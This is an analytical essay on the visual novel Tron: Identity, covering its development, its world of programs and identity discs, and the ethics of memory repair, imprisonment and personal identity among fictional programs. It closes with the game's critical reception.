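# Programs as Persons in the Video Game Tron: Identity

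## The game, its makers and the world it is set in

*Tron: Identity* is a short detective story in the form of a visual novel, a kind of video game in which the player mostly reads dialogue and chooses replies. Card puzzles break up the conversations. Bithell Games, a small British studio, released it on 11 April 2023 for Windows PCs, Macs and the Nintendo Switch, under licence from Disney, which owns the *Tron* films. Mike Bithell, the studio's founder, directed the game and wrote it with Christopher R. Painter. Every character is a computer program. The player plays as Query, a detective who investigates a break-in, partly by repairing the damaged memories of the other programs he meets.

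In the world of Tron: Identity, a program's past and character are stored on a disc that somebody else can take, open and repair, as Query does several times in one night. Philosophers who write about memory and selfhood usually have to invent cases like these, but they are part of ordinary life in this setting.

*Tron: Identity* is a small game. Bithell Games' launch announcement, *Enter a New Grid in TRON: Identity*, gave the price as $14.99, and most players need about the two and a half hours that Willa Rowe reported in *Tron: Identity Transforms Disney's Cult Franchise Into a Cerebral Noir*. After the game's unveiling in 2022, Bithell told TheGamer that Disney had approached the studio and asked what he would do with *Tron*. He already had a bigger action game in mind, the later *Tron: Catalyst* (2025), and he told Hayes Madsen, in *Tron: Catalyst Director Wanted to Lean Into the Series*,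 that he had planned *Identity* as an introduction to it. In *How Tron: Catalyst Fleshes Out the Grid*, he told ComingSoon that the first game was like school, because the team used it to learn the characters, the world and how to work with Disney. The script leaves some questions open because the game was preparation for a larger one.

### Programs, Users and discs

In the first film, *Tron* (1982), a laser turns a game designer named Kevin Flynn into data and sends him into a company's mainframe, where he finds programs living in human shape. According to *The Story*, a summary of the franchise's fiction, each program looks like the person who wrote it and has a function, such as accounting or security, with some freedom in how to perform it. Programs call human beings Users. In *With Disney TRON: Catalyst, Bithell Games gets to make a game about games*, Bryant Francis (2024) recalls a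 minor character named Crom, a compound interest program who begs for mercy.

A Grid is a world of this kind inside a computer. After his first adventure, Flynn built his own Grid on servers in the basement of his video arcade, and he entered and left it as he liked. He made a digital copy of himself, Clu, to help him run it. Clu's task was to create a perfect system.

Almost everyone on Flynn's Grid wears an Identity Disc, a glowing ring that locks onto the upper back. According to *Identity Disc*, an article in the fan-run encyclopedia Tron Wiki, the disc records everything its wearer experiences and holds the code for the wearer's function, directives and access rights. It also has a cutting edge and can be used as a weapon. A direct hit to the head or chest "derezzes" a program (from "deresolution"), which means its body breaks up and it dies.

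The fiction is unsettled about how much of a person is on the disc. A text in the 2025 sequel describes the disc as "on a fundamental level, the core of their processes". Yet a program who loses its disc keeps running, though it deteriorates and may lose its memories, knowledge and personality piece by piece. Rinzler, a fighter in the second film, *Tron: Legacy* (2010), loses both of the discs he carries and still functions. Wearing another program's disc does not turn the wearer into that program. On this evidence, the disc is closer to a running backup than to the mind itself, though most programs cannot do without it for long.

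There is less doubt that changing a disc changes its owner. A projection above the disc's hollow centre displays the contents and allows edits, which take effect at once or after the disc goes back in its dock. Medics edit discs to treat wounds, and programs do so to restyle their hair and clothes. Criminals in the wider franchise deal in forged discs and illegal modifications, and someone with the right tools can insert false memories or wipe a disc clean. Clu went further by developing a process that forces a stream of foreign code through the disc and into a program's mind while drawing the original code out.

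The central activity in *Identity* is repairing characters by working on their discs. The game calls this defragmenting, after the old chore of tidying the scattered files on a hard drive. Bithell told Steven Miller, in *Game Developers Decode Details of TRON: Identity*, that the idea came directly from *Tron: Legacy*, where Flynn repairs an injured character named Quorra in this way.

### The ISOs and their refuge

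Quorra was one of the isomorphic algorithms, or ISOs, which were programs that nobody wrote. They appeared on Flynn's Grid by themselves, starting in 1984, according to the chronology in Tron Wiki's *ISO*. They looked like other programs, but their code was unlike anything a User had written and so intricate that Flynn could barely follow it. They had no built-in function and did not need one. Flynn considered them a miracle, but Clu, who had orders to make the system perfect, saw them as a flaw. He turned on Flynn, seized control and began exterminating them. By the time of *Tron: Legacy*, Quorra is the only ISO left on that Grid.

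*Identity* adds to this history that Flynn had hidden a number of ISOs from Clu on a separate server, the Arq Grid. The name is a pun, as Bithell explains in Game Informer's *Disney And Bithell Games Reveal Tron Identity, Releasing Next Year*. Flynn built "an Ark", a second grid for the ISOs, and promised to come back.

The promise appears in the game's codex, a collection of short texts on its places, characters and recovered memories. Tron Wiki's *Vertical Slice*, an article on the oldest city of the Arq Grid, reproduces the scene. Flynn stands above a small cluster of buildings with a young program named Alpha, while other ISOs work below. Alpha tells him that it will be a great city one day, "in celebration of you, Flynn". Flynn winces. He says they can sort out the details next time, and that he has to go back and give Clu one more chance to give up on his perfect world. Alpha replies,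 "We shall await your return."

The portal between Flynn's Grid and the outside world closed while Flynn was inside, and he never reached the Arq Grid again. The Arq Grid, meant as a temporary shelter, grew into a society with a government and factions, and it has been through at least one war.

Bithell described the setting to TheGamer as "a world created by users, but it's never seen one". This is slightly overstated, since Alpha and the first settlers worked under Flynn's supervision and Alpha talked with him. It is true of the programs who came later, who re-enact the founding. In another codex text, Query looks out at the old city and is uncomfortable seeing "programs miming out traditions they never experienced first hand".

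### Thirty-four years, or a thousand

In the outside world, the story takes place in 2023, thirteen years after *Tron: Legacy*. Time runs much faster inside a Grid, so the ISOs have waited far longer than that. Accounts differ on how much longer, and Bithell's own wording varies. He told Game Informer that players enter the world "hundreds, thousands of years after those events". TheGamer's report of its interview with him gives the gap as centuries. He told Sabina Graves of Gizmodo, in an interview quoted in Tron Wiki's *Core*, that for the programs "it's been millennia that they've been waiting for Flynn to come back". Miller quotes him as saying "over a Millennia", which could mean one or several. According to the codex, the old city has stood for "over a thousand cycles", a cycle being the Grid's unit of time.

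A rough calculation reconciles most of these figures. *The Story* equates the 28 years after Flynn's disappearance in 1989 with more than 1,000 years inside his Grid, or about 36 years inside for every year outside. If the Arq server runs at the same rate, the 34 years from 1989 to 2023 would mean its inhabitants have been on their own for about 1,200 years. That fits "centuries", and also the "thousand cycles" if a cycle is something like a year, but "millennia" in the plural is a stretch. Measured from *Tron: Legacy* instead, the gap is less than 500 years, which makes the "hundreds" in Bithell's first version more accurate than the "thousands".

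The plot requires only that enough time has passed for Users to be a matter of belief rather than living memory, and any of these figures would allow for that.

### Why Bithell left humans out

The absence of Users appealed to Bithell partly because it let him build on the existing *Tron* stories without being "beholden" to them, he told TheGamer. It also let him write about programs who still believe in the Users and others who think that Users never really existed. He told Game Informer that earlier characters from the films would appear only as legends, whom some of the population see as gods and others hate. He told Gizmodo that he had asked himself what the politics and philosophy of such a place would be.

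Bithell had written artificial characters before. His first commercial success, *Thomas Was Alone*, has a cast of plain geometric shapes, and Francis observes that they seem aware that they exist in a game and have certain abilities there. *Subsurface Circular* (2017) is closer to *Tron: Identity*, and it was the first thing Bithell thought of when Disney asked him for an idea. The player is a robot detective who rides a train beneath a human city and questions the robots who get on and off. These robots, called Teks, are the city's workforce and answer to human management. When the detective takes up a case without orders, management sends two other robots, who use an override code to remove it from its post and leave it to report for reassignment. Bithell wanted the game to deal with the ethics and politics of a sentient workforce, and the player's final decision is whether a robot uprising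 goes ahead.

He told Francis that if you are making a video game, you may as well engage with what a video game is, and that this has drawn the studio to "stories about AI, robots, and aliens". A character who is software in the story is also software in fact, so it can face rules, loops and hard limits without the writers having to explain them away. His explanation also means that whatever *Identity* offers on the subject of machine minds came out of an interest in games rather than a thesis.

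### A cast that nobody wrote

The robots of *Subsurface Circular* have a management that can reassign them, but no human has that power over the programs of *Identity*. Explaining why he wanted ISOs, Bithell told Miller that typical programs follow the code their Users gave them, whereas these ISOs "have begun questioning the world around them". Two years later he told Madsen that ISOs have "our intelligence and our emotional complexity", and arguably a potential beyond ours. He said this let him write about culture in a way that would be hard with "simpler programs".

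This choice gives the game an easier case for personhood than written software would. If a written program says it is afraid, its author may have made it say so, and then the words are evidence about the author and little evidence about the program. If somebody wrote the program to do a job, that person can plausibly claim that it is a tool and that switching it off or altering it is the owner's business. Neither objection applies to an ISO, because nobody composed its fears or commissioned it. Query is a detective, and the programs he questions include a guard and an archivist, but no User gave them those posts. The director has also decreed that they think and feel as people do, so a player who accepts the premise has already granted most of what a sceptic about machine minds would want argued.

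The films make it harder to separate the two kinds of program. Flynn guessed that ISOs differ from the rest in having free will, which nobody can program. Tron Wiki's editors object that many written programs in the series also show initiative, make choices and change. They have a point. Crom was written to calculate compound interest, yet he pleads as if he wants to live. If written programs already have wills, ISOs differ from them mostly in origin, and Bithell could have told much the same story about abandoned accounting programs. It would have been harder to persuade players that those characters were persons, but the story would have applied more directly to software that people actually write.

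Even ISOs, the programs that nobody wrote, can be altered. They wear discs like everyone else, and anyone who holds a disc and knows how to read it can change what is on it. Flynn was able to repair the code of Quorra, an ISO, while she was unconscious.

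## What the story says about programs as persons

The story takes place over one night in the Repository, the archive at the centre of the ISOs' oldest city. An explosion has blown open a vault there, and something is missing. In a review for RPGFan, Peter Triezenberg (2023) describes the crime as "a theft where nobody at the scene remembers what was even stolen". According to Munro (2023) in *Video Game Review*, the explosion also caused this memory loss by destroying data on the witnesses' discs. Query therefore has to work out what the crime was before he can identify the culprit.

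### The programs in the building

Prinz, the Repository's administrator, has sent for Query. Query belongs to the Disciples of Tron, an order of investigators sworn to find the truth without interfering. As he arrives, three programs on a light cycle, the series' glowing motorcycle, nearly run him over. Grish, the guard at the entrance, asks, "Bit of trouble on the road there chief?"

Grish is a veteran of the Adjunct War, in which rebels resisted Core's attempt to take over facilities across the Grid. According to the codex entry in Tron Wiki's *Grish*, the war did not so much change him "as reveal his true function", which is protecting the Repository and his fellow programs. The phrase is strange for an ISO, because nobody wrote ISOs to do anything. Grish seems to have found his function as a human soldier might, by learning in a war what he was good at and then taking a job that needed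 it. On the way to the elevator, he realises that some of his memories are missing and asks Query to repair his disc.

Upstairs, Prinz gives Query permission to search the Vault and the Library. He wants the culprit, though Rowe adds that he would settle for a scapegoat.

Grish has locked up a visitor named Sierra in the Library. Sierra is an ambassador of the Automata, a separate society of ISOs who live in a territory called the Sprawl. He has an alibi, because the archivist, Ada, was showing him round when the vault exploded. Neither Ada nor Grish has mentioned this to Prinz or to Query. According to Tron Wiki's *Sierra*, he thinks this is because they are loyal to Core and look down on the Automata. He is hardly a neutral judge, but the silence is awkward for Ada in any case, because BreezeWiki's *Ada*, on a mirror of the fan encyclopedia, describes her as a librarian who finds the truth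 and preserves it for future generations.

Then a rebel called Proxy turns up on the landing pad, and Prinz asks Query to deal with her, which is a guard's job, not a detective's. Proxy fought beside Grish in the war and has since lived outside Core's hierarchy. According to Volodymyr Azimoff's *Guide to Keeping Everyone Alive*, a player's walkthrough of the game, she tries to abduct Prinz for what he knows about something called the Key.

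The remaining witness is Cass, a very young program in the uniform of a Vault guard, who has lost their memory. (The script uses "they" for Cass.)

### What was in the vault

Fans have generally taken the uniform at face value. BreezeWiki's *Cass* lists Cass's function as "Security Program" and says they were stationed at the Vault on the night of the break-in, but Cass's own memories contradict this.

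In a codex text called "The Silhouette", Cass kneels in cuffs in a cold cell, with no idea where they are or how long they have been there. A guard comes in, asks "You alright, kid?" and leaves a uniform on the floor for Cass to wear because they are cold. He wants them to keep quiet about where they got it. "I'm not meant to fraternise," he explains. "You're dangerous." If Query repairs Cass's disc, Cass can name the guard as Horii and remembers him as "kinder than he needed to be". Tron Wiki's *Horii* reproduces the scene and Cass's account of it.

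The scene leaves open where the cell is, but one of the game's achievements, awards that players collect, points to the vault. Steam's *Global Gameplay Stats* describes "Safety Measures" as an award for putting "a program back in their place", and Azimoff earned it by letting Grish take Cass "back to the Vault". That phrase could also fit a guard, but a player who commented on the guide describes Grish as wanting to take Cass prisoner. In the sequel, according to Tron Wiki, Core recaptures Cass several times because it fears their knowledge and powers. All this strongly suggests that Core kept Cass in the vault and that Cass is the missing item. It doesn't explain Proxy's Key, which may be a separate object.

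The explosion probably came from Cass as well. In the sequel, a program warns the heroine about Cass's tendency to explode, and in Azimoff's playthrough of *Identity*, an explosion from Cass killed Ada as she ran towards Cass. If the same thing happened in the vault, there may have been no break-in. The thief, the stolen property and one of the witnesses would all be Cass, who wiped everyone's memory of the event, including their own, while disguised as staff. This is an inference from Cass's behaviour elsewhere, and it does not rule out an accomplice.

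### A person filed as information

Core locked Cass up because Cass can see events before they happen. When Query repairs the disc, he and Cass discover that one of the visions is the end of the Arq Grid.

A codex text called "Imposing Building" explains why a government would put such a program in an archive. Core fears only information. It is wary of knowledge of the Users, new code, new practices "and even programs themselves", and it puts anything threatening into the Repository. Human archives and prisons are separate institutions with different rules, but programs consist of data, so one building on the Grid can be both. Core's officials can therefore imprison a program by the same procedure they would use to store a document, which requires no charge, defence or release date.

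Yet the guards know that Cass is a person. Core forbids them to fraternise with Cass, an order that would make no sense if Cass were only a file. Horii also says that "they can't keep you here forever", as if Cass were serving a sentence. Core, then, knows that Cass is a person, and its mistake is to decide that the danger matters more.

Core could defend this. Its bargain with the public is a degree of comfort and freedom in return for protection and the rule of law, and a program who explodes is a threat to the public. Human governments quarantine people who have done nothing wrong. Core could also argue that news of the world's imminent end might cause a panic. But a quarantine only justifies keeping someone apart from others, not cuffing them, keeping them in the cold, or leaving them ignorant of where they are. Suppressing the vision is even harder to defend, because a society that does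 not know its world is ending cannot try to save it.

Captivity may also have made Cass forget part of their past. According to BreezeWiki, Cass had been in a dark, cold box for as long as they had lived. But in another recovered memory, "Distractions", Cass sits at the root of a data tree, a treelike store of records, and examines the shards that have fallen from it. A friend calls, the two smile at each other, and Cass goes back to the shards. The accounts differ most likely because Cass had a friend and some freedom before the cell, and later forgot them.

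How serious this wrong is depends on whether Cass can feel it, and the script gives no argument that Cass can. The narration states that Cass is cold, and the player believes it as a reader believes a novel. The characters in the Repository quarrel about guilt, rank and danger, and they take everyone's inner life for granted. Triezenberg notes that players have to "buy in" to the idea of sentient programs. The story is better evidence of how a society might behave after it had accepted that programs were persons.

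### Suspicion, murder and neutrality

Sierra, one of the Automata, is a person the others find hard to read. Most of the Automata no longer look like Users. Those who travel outside the Sprawl take a more human shape to put others at ease, but according to BreezeWiki's *Automata*, they are still twice the height of an ordinary program, with very pale, stretched faces. Sierra visited the Repository as a gesture of good faith. When Query accuses him of the theft, he replies with a bitterly sarcastic confession.

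Sierra's codex entry is written from Query's point of view. Query finds Sierra difficult to judge because the Automata do not let outsiders into their territory, and he wonders whether Sierra is frustrated because he is innocent or because he has been caught. He does not doubt that Sierra is frustrated. Sierra is denied the benefit of the doubt about what he did because his face is alien and his culture unfamiliar, but no one denies that he has a mind. He is like a foreigner under suspicion. His alibi depends on a witness whose employer distrusts the Automata, and Query can accept it and still leave him locked in.

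Prinz's case concerns guilt rather than suspicion. BreezeWiki's *Prinz* summarises the codex memory "A New Rubric", which shows how he got his job. He was the pupil of the Repository's first administrator for more than a hundred cycles. The administrator grew old and still would not accept him as successor, so Prinz derezzed him and took the post.

Replacing an old program with a newer one is routine on real computers, but in the story it is murder, because the old administrator had a life and did not want to lose it. No User wrote Prinz, so the ambition and the crime are his own. Programs in the story can commit injustice, as Prinz does, as well as suffer it, as Cass and Sierra do, and both are ordinary parts of being a person.

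Query tries to stay out of all this. Disciples of Tron aim to leave no mark on the places they investigate, and his name suits the job, since a database query is a request for information that normally leaves the data unchanged. The rule would work if the witnesses were records, but his questions affect them. Once Query has heard Sierra's alibi, leaving the door locked is a decision to keep an innocent program in prison. After he helps Cass remember, Cass knows that the jailers will want them back. Nintendo Life's reviewer observes that Query gets pulled out of his "centrist position" into decisions about life and death. According to BreezeWiki's *Query*, Query himself remarks that his order would not approve of the choices he has made.

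The Disciples might reply that this is a reason for better discipline, and that a detective who starts rescuing people will soon choose findings that justify the rescues. That concern has some merit, but whatever his order calls his silence, a detective who knows that a prisoner is innocent and says nothing is helping to keep the prisoner locked up.

### The religion of the Users

Prinz keeps an enormous collection of User objects in his office, although some may be replicas. He believes Flynn will come back and that until then programs should defer to their creators. "Much like the Users, I enjoy a little theater," he says. Query, who grew up on stories of Tron, finds a Tron figurine in the collection.

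The faith extends well beyond Prinz's office. The sequel's codex mentions a taboo on depicting Flynn, so a statue at the site of his last talk with Alpha, the city's founder, shows only Alpha, his head tilted as if listening to someone unseen. Even Cass, who was held captive in a building run by the Users' most devoted follower, says "Thank the Users" for Horii's kindness. This may be only a figure of speech for Cass, but such phrases come from a culture in which belief is the norm.

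The Automata think that the Users are a myth and that people who believe in them are foolish and cannot be trusted. Their society formed after Flynn's visits stopped. The films show that the Users are real, but the Automata's disbelief is reasonable for programs who have had no sign of a User for a thousand cycles. Query does not fully share their view, but he admits that he sympathizes with them more than he would like.

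Core treats knowledge of the Users as dangerous, yet it has put a User zealot in charge of its archive. These choices are compatible because a program can believe in the Users without knowing much about them. Believers who cannot check anything about Flynn must rely on whoever holds the records, and the records reflect poorly on the faith. A program who read that Flynn winced at Alpha's tribute would learn that the god of the Arq Grid was embarrassed to be worshipped.

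According to the codex text on the Repository's district, Core does share the data it has approved, and has thereby "turned a system of control into a public utility". Parks and public galleries surround the Repository, and streams of energy run from the top of the building through the Library to the lobby and back, as a display of Core's rank over the population. Query finds the display irritating and thinks that such grand statements distract from more complicated truths.

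Rowe concludes that the Repository has come to represent the use of belief and knowledge as tools of oppression, and that Prinz's piety is largely a means to power. She writes that Flynn designed it as a centre of knowledge for programs to use, which would make Core's restrictions a betrayal of his gift. Tron Wiki credits the building to Core, which would make it an instrument of control from the start. Either way, most of the population probably wouldn't call this oppression. In the sequel's codex, most programs barely notice the slow loss of their rights, and the republic "feels safe, and therefore happy". Core needs less force while people are content with the history it gives them.

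### What the programs owe Flynn

Prinz responds to this by deferring to the Users. A written program might have some reason to agree with him, because a User gave it its existence and purpose. ISOs have no such reason, since Flynn rescued them but did not write them. Being rescued is a reason for gratitude, but not for lifelong obedience, which Flynn did not ask for. Even if Prinz is right that the Users exist and that Flynn saved his people, it does not follow that Users are superior or that anyone should take orders in their name.

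The Automata conclude that programs owe nothing, since there is nobody to owe it to. The argument fails if Flynn was real, but much of their practical conclusion still holds, because they can say instead that nobody wrote them and that the one User they had never came back. Flynn may even owe the programs something, since he made a promise to people who depended on him, and they waited. The game's description on Steam, the online shop, calls the Arq Grid "forgotten by its creator", which is unfair to a man who was trapped on another server. But the programs cannot tell whether their creator is unable to return or has lost interest, and they have to decide how to live either way.

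Cass's vision makes the decision urgent. A believer who learns that the Grid is about to end can hope that Flynn will arrive in time, and may think it presumptuous to alter what he built. A program who expects no one to come has to start looking for a remedy at once. The believer would do better to start looking as well, since programs who wait for Flynn could lose everything if he doesn't return, and looking would do little harm if he does.

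## What the player does to other programs' memories and lives

Query can't learn everything by asking questions, because the explosion has left gaps in the witnesses' memories. At key moments he borrows a witness's disc, and the player repairs it by solving a card puzzle.

### How the puzzle works

A damaged disc appears as a ring of cards with a break at the top. Each card has a number and a symbol. The player moves one card onto another with the same number or symbol, which pushes the second card off the disc. No card can cross the break. The player wins by reducing the ring to a set number of cards.

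Reviewers disagree about how far a card can move. Triezenberg writes "up to three spaces", which would allow a move of two. Maxi-Geek's *Tron: Identity - Review*, Film Stories' *TRON: Identity review* and Rowe all say that a card moves either one space or three. They are almost certainly right, because a rule that skips two is so odd that three writers are unlikely to have all reported it by mistake. Laughing Place's *Everything to Know About “Tron: Identity”* also reports that the puzzles are based on solitaire, and an old form of solitaire called Accordion has the same rule. In Accordion, a card may go onto its neighbour or onto the card three places along.

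Suppose a disc holds the five cards below, with made-up symbols, and the target is two. Three of the cards are circles, but at the start none of them can move onto another. The 5 is two spaces from each of the other two circles, and the break separates the circle 7 from the 3. The only legal match is between the two 7s, which are three spaces apart.

| Move | Cards on the disc, clockwise from the break |
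|---|---|
| Start | 7 circle, 2 square, 5 circle, 7 triangle, 3 circle |
| 7 circle onto 7 triangle | 2 square, 5 circle, 7 circle, 3 circle |
| 3 circle onto 7 circle | 2 square, 5 circle, 3 circle |
| 3 circle onto 5 circle | 2 square, 3 circle |

The direction of the first move matters, because a player who put the triangle onto the circle would lose a circle from the ring and could not get below three cards.

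Later discs add cards that copy themselves or swap places if the player leaves them too long. According to Stevivor's *Tron Identity Review*, players can undo as many moves as they like and have the computer make three moves per puzzle. Shacknews calls the puzzles timed, but Nintendo Life found no time limit, so any clock probably just measures the player's speed. An optional second objective earns small rewards, such as new colours for Query's disc.

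### Complaints about the puzzles

Several reviewers thought the puzzles got in the way of the story. Press Start's *TRON: Identity Review* (2023) is the harshest, arguing that they continually distract from the game's real strength, its writing. It adds that Query himself eventually says he has had enough for one night. The Film Stories reviewer began to groan inwardly whenever another puzzle appeared. Nintendo Life's reviewer did better after giving up on planning ahead, and Matt Miller (2023), in *Grid-Based Decision-Making*, usually solved them by trial and error. Others enjoyed the puzzles, including Rowe and the Maxi-Geek reviewer, who took some time to get used to the rules.

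Players can skip the puzzles from the pause menu, and Shacknews confirms that there is no penalty. Matt Miller did this on his second playthrough. When a player skips a puzzle, the story continues as if Query had repaired the memory, because the recovered memories are the main clues.

The puzzles also represent Query's work poorly. The player succeeds by discarding cards, whereas Query is restoring memories, and defragmenting a real hard drive deletes nothing. The cards have nothing to do with the disc's owner, so repairing an old soldier's mind feels the same as repairing a frightened prisoner's. Because the player has unlimited undo, nothing can go wrong, and Query never has to warn Grish about possible damage. That risk would be one of the first things a real patient asked about before letting anyone work on their memory.

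### Consent and the two discs

According to Film Stories, characters usually hand Query a disc and ask him to repair it. Grish does so in the lobby. He knows that some of his memories are gone and wants them back, and that is about as much as anyone with amnesia can know when they agree to treatment.

The player probably can't refuse Grish the repair. According to BreezeWiki, the player's choices determine whether Grish likes Query, but the wiki presents the repair as a fixed event, after which the two go up to meet Prinz. The fan encyclopedias don't describe what Grish recovers.

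Grish's consent is still a problem. Query is a detective, and Grish is a witness who turns out to have kept quiet about Sierra's alibi. When Grish hands over his disc for repair, he also gives evidence to an investigator, and he has little choice, because Query seems to be the only program in the building who can repair it. If a man takes a broken phone to the only repair shop in town, which the police run, he has agreed to the repair, but it is much less clear that he has agreed to a search. Query could deal with this by telling Grish beforehand what he will do with anything he sees.

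With Cass, the player decides whether to repair the disc, according to Tron Wiki. Azimoff advises repairing it "as many times as it takes", so Cass apparently needs more than one session. Even if Cass asks for help as Grish did, they are less able than Grish to know what they are asking for, because they have forgotten the cell and the restored memories include the vision of the Grid's end. Query and Cass discover the vision together, so Cass cannot choose whether to share it.

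Doctors face a similar difficulty with Huntington's disease, an incurable hereditary illness. A test can tell people at risk whether they will develop it, but many choose not to be tested. Unlike Cass, who doesn't know what is on the disc, they know what the test is for.

The case for going ahead is still stronger. Without the memory, Cass doesn't know that their own government is a danger to them, and nobody else learns that the Grid needs saving. Query should warn Cass that the missing memories may be terrible, and stop if Cass says no. The game lets the player decide as Query, but the decision should be Cass's.

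It is less clear whether Query sees Prinz's memory. The codex labels the account of how Prinz murdered his teacher a "Memory", the same heading it gives to Cass's scenes. Prinz seems unlikely to have volunteered it, so either Query came across it on a disc that Prinz gave him for some other reason, or the game shows it to the player without Query's knowledge. If Query did see it, he has learned of a murder that Prinz never confessed.

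### Reading, restoring and rewriting

Reading, restoring and rewriting are easy to confuse because they all involve the same disc. Reading a disc reveals what its owner knows, and the usual objection is that this invades the owner's privacy. Restoring a disc changes the owner, but the owner's past determines what the result should be. Rewriting a disc changes the owner to suit whoever does the editing.

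Query reads and restores other programs' memories. Judging by the reviews and guides, the player never rewrites them, so a player who wants Grish to be friendlier has to be nice to him rather than change his memory.

The films show programs being both restored and rewritten. Flynn's repair of Quorra, which the game's puzzles are modeled on, is a restoration. She is unconscious and cannot agree to it, but Flynn is justified in assuming she would want to be saved, as surgeons assume of unconscious patients. Query usually has less need for this assumption because the programs he works on are awake and he can ask them.

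Clu rewrote Tron, the heroic security program of the first film, as a masked enforcer called Rinzler, in 1989 according to Tron Wiki's *Rinzler*. Clu kept Tron's useful skill and determination but replaced his loyalties. During an aerial chase in *Tron: Legacy*, Rinzler meets Flynn's eyes and begins to remember once saving him. He overcomes Clu's programming, crashes his aircraft into Clu's and falls into the sea, where his lights change from orange to Tron's white.

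Until the flashbacks began, Rinzler couldn't tell that someone else had created his loyalty to Clu. Restored memories raise the same worry, because editors in the *Tron* stories can insert false ones. Grish can't tell from the memory alone whether Query has returned his own past or a convincing forgery, so he has to trust Query or find other evidence. The sequel supports Cass's recovered memory. Horii, the kind guard in that memory, appears in the sequel, where Core has dismissed him for giving Cass the clothes.

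A restorer can also mislead without forging anything. If Query returned only the memories that made Grish useful to the investigation, every memory would be genuine, but Query would have decided what sort of person Grish became. A restorer has to try to return everything the owner has lost, unless the owner asks for less.

Grish's missing memories also test the idea that a program simply is its disc. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke offers a useful comparison, though this is an interpretation and not an argument the game makes. He held roughly that you are the same person as someone in the past if you can remember that person's experiences as your own. A disc that records everything its wearer experiences seems to fit this theory well. But Grish asks for *his* memories back, and on Locke's theory experiences he can't remember are not his. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 that the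 theory contradicts itself. He imagined an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, which the officer still remembered. By Locke's test the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. The same problem arises if we suppose that Grish has forgotten the explosion but remembers the war. The guard on duty during the explosion remembered the war too, so he and the Grish in the lobby are both the same person as the soldier, and therefore as each other. Yet the Grish in the lobby remembers nothing of the explosion, so by Locke's test he is not that guard. Later followers of Locke avoid the contradiction by treating overlapping memories, such as the war memories these two share, as enough to make them one person. On that view the lost memories belong to Grish even before Query repairs the disc. The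 disc is an important record of who he has been, but damage to it doesn't make him a different person.

### Choices over lives

Query can't edit anybody's character, but he can keep a program locked up, hand one back to their jailers, or kill one. Bithell told TheGamer that several characters are ones "you can just derez", and that doing so changes everything that follows.

Sierra asks Query to let him out of the Library, since he is innocent. He is furious if Query refuses, but if Query lets him go, he promises to remember it and holds nothing against him. When Proxy lands on the roof, Query can let her in, or bar her way and end up killing her in self-defence. Grish's attitude to Query depends on many smaller choices, and Tron Wiki says he has the largest relationship tree of any character. The first of these choices comes before the two have met, when the player decides whether Query dodges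 a light cycle or stands his ground.

These decisions affect one another in ways that Query can't foresee. Azimoff worked out how to finish the game with everyone alive, although he was unsure exactly what triggered some of the outcomes. He let Proxy in, and she took Prinz hostage. He then had to let her escape with Prinz, because Query's disc kills Prinz if Query tries to stop her. He kept Sierra locked up, which made Ada distrust Query and kept her safe from Cass's explosion. Finally, he let Grish take Cass back to the vault. If Query refuses, Cass kills Grish, though a commenter on the guide describes the standoff killing Cass instead.

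In Azimoff's playthrough, keeping everyone alive required Query to keep an innocent program in prison, allow a kidnapping and return Cass to captivity. He found this the least satisfying way to play. Everyone was angry with him, and Query ended up alone.

On a first playthrough, neither Query nor the player knows that freeing Sierra could lead to Ada's death. If Query leaves Sierra in the Library and Ada lives, he has still wronged an innocent prisoner, and Ada's survival is luck. Someone who judges actions only by their results might still say that six surviving programs are worth the anger. A player who has finished the game once and starts again knows what is coming, much as Cass does, and could reasonably decide that saving Ada's life justifies keeping Sierra in the Library for a few more hours, though Sierra, who knows nothing about it, would still deserve an apology.

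### One ending or several

Bithell wanted to avoid the familiar kind of game choice in which the player acts good or bad "in an abstract way" and then gets a matching ending. He compared this to getting a report card and told TheGamer that it had always felt "very shallow" to him, because players weren't really interacting with their choices. He preferred decisions with immediate and sometimes surprising consequences that the player has to deal with for the rest of the story. He also wanted to improve on his earlier text games, where he said the choices hadn't felt important enough.

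The deaths fit his description well. A player who kills Proxy on the roof never faces the kidnapping, and one who befriends Ada may lose her. The game does record what happened, but without rating it as good or bad. The codex has a branching chart of the player's decisions for each character, and Azimoff's run without deaths earns an achievement called "Compromised System".

Accounts differ on how many endings the game has. Heidy Vargas, the game's producer at Disney, promised "multiple endings" in the interview with Steven Miller, and the reviewers at Film Stories, Nintendo Life and Shacknews also say there are several. Laughing Place reported that many different stories lead to a single ending. An unsigned *Tron Identity Review* supports that account. The reviewer played through four times, making choices as different as possible, and got slightly different versions of the same conclusion.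 In each, the last act was about how Query leaves the building, and it closed with Query's monologue about why the player's choices would matter in the future.

They are counting different things. The plot always ends with Query leaving the Repository and the fate of the Grid unresolved, but playthroughs differ in who is still alive, who trusts him and whether he leaves alone. "Multiple endings" is accurate if an ending includes what has happened to the characters, as it should in a story that treats them as persons. Vargas also promised "a completely different journey each time", which was an exaggeration.

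## What reviewers made of the game and how its sequel continued the story

Critics thought *Tron: Identity* was good but slight. Metacritic, a website that averages reviewers' scores, gives it 67 out of 100 on PC and 74 on the Switch. The two versions are essentially the same, so the gap probably reflects which critics reviewed each one. OpenCritic's *Tron: Identity Reviews* places it in the 51st percentile of games on that site. Rowe gave it 8 out of 10 for Inverse, Triezenberg gave it 80 out of 100 for RPGFan, Sarah LeBoeuf of IGN gave it 7 out of 10, and Munro gave it 6.5.

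Most reviewers admired the writing and wanted more of it. Triezenberg gave the story 90 and the gameplay 60. LeBoeuf thought the game well worth playing, but more like a first chapter than a complete story. Jason Fanelli of GameSpot, who also gave it 7, wrote that its brevity held it back. Munro finished in under two hours and called it "a frustratingly small sliver of a much larger story". Nintendo Life's reviewer also felt that the ending was more like a beginning, but reported that one playthrough took about ten hours. That figure is probably a mistake, since the same sentence calls the game *Tron: Legacy*, and a reader questioned the figure in the comments.

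### Whether reviewers cared about the programs

The game lasts two or three hours, and in that time Rowe got to know its six characters well enough to care what happened to them. She calls the programs on duty that night a "skeleton crew of people", which may only be habit, but she also writes about them as people who must each face their own part in what the Repository stands for. She thought the player's choices changed the larger story very little, but she didn't object because her enjoyment came from the conversations. Nintendo Life's reviewer felt that every character was hiding something and found their reactions to Query's questions believable.

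Toussaint Egan of Polygon found the story "dramatically stimulating and entertaining" and recommended it to newcomers as well as fans. Egan was more interested in the ideas than in any one character. Egan also expected other players to reach a different truth about the case, since both truth and identity in the game depend on perspective.

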